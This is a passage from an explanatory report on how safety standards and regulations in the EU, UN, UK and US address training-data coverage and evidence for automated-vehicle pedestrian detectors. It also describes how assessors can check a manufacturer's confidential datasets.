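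The nine properties do not include balance, one of the four that Ashmore and colleagues proposed. Yet when Hawkins applies the specification to traffic signs, he requires equal numbers of each sign, so at least one expert in the field does not read the definition as banning rebalancing.

The phrase "phenomenon to be captured" allows a more workable reading. If the phenomenon is the appearance of children who step into the road, the images should show the ages, clothes, movements and lighting found there, which a thousand images of one child would not do. Such children can still be more common in the data than on the road.

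Developers can also set separate targets for the training and test data, and relate only the test results to how often situations occur on the road. An assessor would then need to see both targets and the reasons for them. Without those reasons, the developers could describe any accidental excess of sunny motorway scenes as deliberate.

### UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists topics that the safety case must address, including machine learning and its training data, and gives examples of common mistakes. Developers choose their own arguments and acceptance levels, and an independent assessor checks the result. Developers could argue that a detector generalises to a class missing from the training data, but they would have to acknowledge the gap.

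The Dutch research institute TNO (2025) considers ISO 21448 and UL 4600 insufficient for data-driven AI. It points out that specifying an ODD mathematically is complex and that a finite number of tests must represent a vast range of inputs. Both difficulties are real, though TNO has an interest in finding the standards inadequate because it offers its own testing method.

ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It mainly concerns the whole vehicle and adds little to ISO/PAS 8800 on training data. It replaced ISO/TR 4804, a 2020 technical report with an annex on deep neural networks.

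### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Among binding texts, Article 10 of the EU AI Act comes closest to the coverage claim. It requires the training, validation and testing data of high-risk AI systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must also identify gaps in the data and ways to address them, and take account of where and in what circumstances people will use the system.

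The word "sufficiently" allows more over-sampling than the definition in ISO/PAS 8800 does. But a developer with good test results would still have to comply with Article 10, because the duty applies to the data itself.

Article 10 of the AI Act does not apply directly to a pedestrian detector in a type-approved car, because Article 2 exempts products under the EU's type-approval laws from most of the Act. Under these laws, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. The Act amends those laws so that the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk AI, including Article 10, into account when it adopts future rules for AI safety components in vehicles. Carmakers could therefore face data requirements later, in a form the Commission chooses.

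The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which predates the AI Act, contains the existing rules for fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers must document that their system poses no unreasonable risk. The 2022 text mentions 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, as an indicative acceptance criterion, but manufacturers may justify another measure. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, has issued technical guidance on scenario coverage and safety targets under this regulation.

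### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations voted for two texts that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), one is a UN Regulation, which binds the countries that apply it, including EU members, Japan and South Korea. The other is a Global Technical Regulation (GTR), a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada.

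UN Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation will be adopted and take effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. The vote established the template, GTR 26, without this waiting period, but each country must still decide how to put it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country that finds it cannot do so must explain why in writing.

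Both texts require the vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They also require a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring after deployment. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the texts rely more on these measures than on strict tests with pass/fail limits. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary, likewise finds no quantitative performance requirements in the draft GTR.

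The regulation does require coverage, but of the scenarios in which the manufacturer tests the vehicle. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph under which manufacturers must explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage and has a commercial reason to stress this, but the paragraphs it quotes are fairly clear. A manufacturer could therefore meet the requirement for wheelchair users in fog through tests, without showing that the training data contained any.

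This is close to the argument from generalisation, and it also depends on a list of situations. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises the Commission's proposed guidance for judging whether test coverage is sufficient. Assessors would consider the operating environment, the vehicle's abilities, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules together, because none of these is enough alone.

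The drafting group also had trouble deciding what belongs on the list. In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road users". According to the same session reports, the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question.

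UN work on training data is at an earlier stage. The proposal that led to a UN group on AI in vehicles warned that approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how such AI is developed. The group's April draft lists data management among five lifecycle stages with possible risks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also reports that in October Japan proposed a three-step review of end-to-end models that could lead to specific requirements. Japan's concerns include that a model's behaviour is hard to reproduce and that the cause of an accident is hard to find.

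### Britain and the United States

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a legal standard for the vehicle and contains no duty about training data. The government must publish a statement of safety principles, designed so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025, the government said it aimed to bring the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027. The Act also makes it an offence for a company to withhold safety information or give false information about safety, which is important where officials can't inspect everything.

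American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can require a recall if it finds a safety defect, so the main federal check comes after deployment. Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving was in force. NHTSA has since begun to update its voluntary guidance, and the update may include chapters on safety cases and on verification and validation. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027, according to the summary of NHTSA's presentation.

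### Process evidence or measured outcomes?

Process evidence describes how developers worked, for example how they chose classes, checked labels and separated the test data. Outcome evidence consists of results, such as miss rates and crash rates.

In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed to the UN group that manufacturers run an AI management system covering data, model development, testing and changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, this would avoid the need for special AI tests of each product and for re-approval of model updates. One argument for process evidence is that severe outcomes are too rare to measure before launch. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death. Waymo's fleet would need almost six years to drive that long, at two million miles a week and an average speed of 20 miles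 per hour. A simple lane-keeping aid is much easier to test. Werling and colleagues give one failure per 1,000 hours as a possible limit, and showing that a system meets it would take about 3,000 hours without a failure.

However, a well-documented process can produce a system with a serious weakness, such as SMIRK's difficulty with the construction worker. The documents help explain the weakness, but they could not have shown how often SMIRK would miss him.

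The proposal to avoid renewed approval is also hard to defend for a perception model. A description of automotive AI summarised by GlobalAutoRegs is stricter and treats a retrained model as a new version that needs fresh validation and assessment. This seems right, since two networks trained on the same data can have different weaknesses, so an unchanged process is weak evidence that an updated model still detects children as well as before.

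Developers can obtain outcome evidence sooner by measuring near misses. The Commission tested such indicators on recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The indicators distinguished crashes from normal driving quite well, with a reported area under the curve of 0.883 for the distance to the vehicle ahead and 0.832 for the time to collision, where 0.5 would be no better than guessing. But if an automated car calculates them from its own detections, a pedestrian it never detects will not appear in its log as a near miss. An independent sensor or a human reviewer would have to find those cases.

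A Tsinghua University presentation described in GlobalAutoRegs' *SOTIF and ADS Driving Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes an index for the known and unknown hazardous scenarios in ISO 21448. It would measure how complete the list of known scenarios is and how credible the checks for unknown ones are. The presenter acknowledged that unknown scenarios remain even after extensive testing, so the index would still rely on judgement.

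### Checking a confidential dataset

Manufacturers rarely publish their training data, because it has commercial value and shows identifiable people. An assessor can still check a good deal at the company's premises:

- **Counts:** The assessor compares the class list with the ODD and the hazard analysis, then asks for the number of images in each combination. An empty cell for wheelchair users in fog is visible without opening any images.
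- **Labels:** The assessor picks 300 images at random from the full index. If all the labels are correct, the share of wrongly labelled images is at most about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. For a rare class with 50 images, the assessor can look at all of them.
- **Separation:** Recording times and locations reveal whether the same street or person appears in both the training and the test data.
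- **Later changes:** The company can give the assessor a cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset before training. If anyone changes a file afterwards, the fingerprint will no longer match.

These checks work only if the company shows the assessor the whole index. The fingerprint proves that a dataset has not changed, but not that the company trained the model on it. For a pretrained model, the company may not have the original data to show. The assessor also cannot count examples of a class that nobody has labelled.

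Tests with the assessor's own examples avoid some of these problems, because the developers cannot train on images they have never seen. Proposed guidance on confirmatory tests under Regulation 185 lets assessors base scenarios on the system's description and the claims in its safety case. They may test inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it, and they may use simulation. A few hundred tests could expose a weakness as large as the one SMIRK had with the construction worker, but they could not confirm a miss rate of 0.01 per cent.

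Assessors may also lack clear instructions. In September 2026, the UK identified requirements in Regulation 185 that have no specific assessment provisions. In another document, the UK and its approval authority considered approving an automated driving system separately from the vehicle, which would avoid repeated assessments of the same system in different models. They warned that companies might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. If a supplier trained the detector, the carmaker that signs the safety case may not have seen the dataset.

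The UN has set up a task force on sharing information about scenarios, and its first meeting is planned for 17 December 2026. If manufacturers share descriptions of difficult situations, an assessor could compare one company's class list with what other companies have encountered, without seeing anyone's images.
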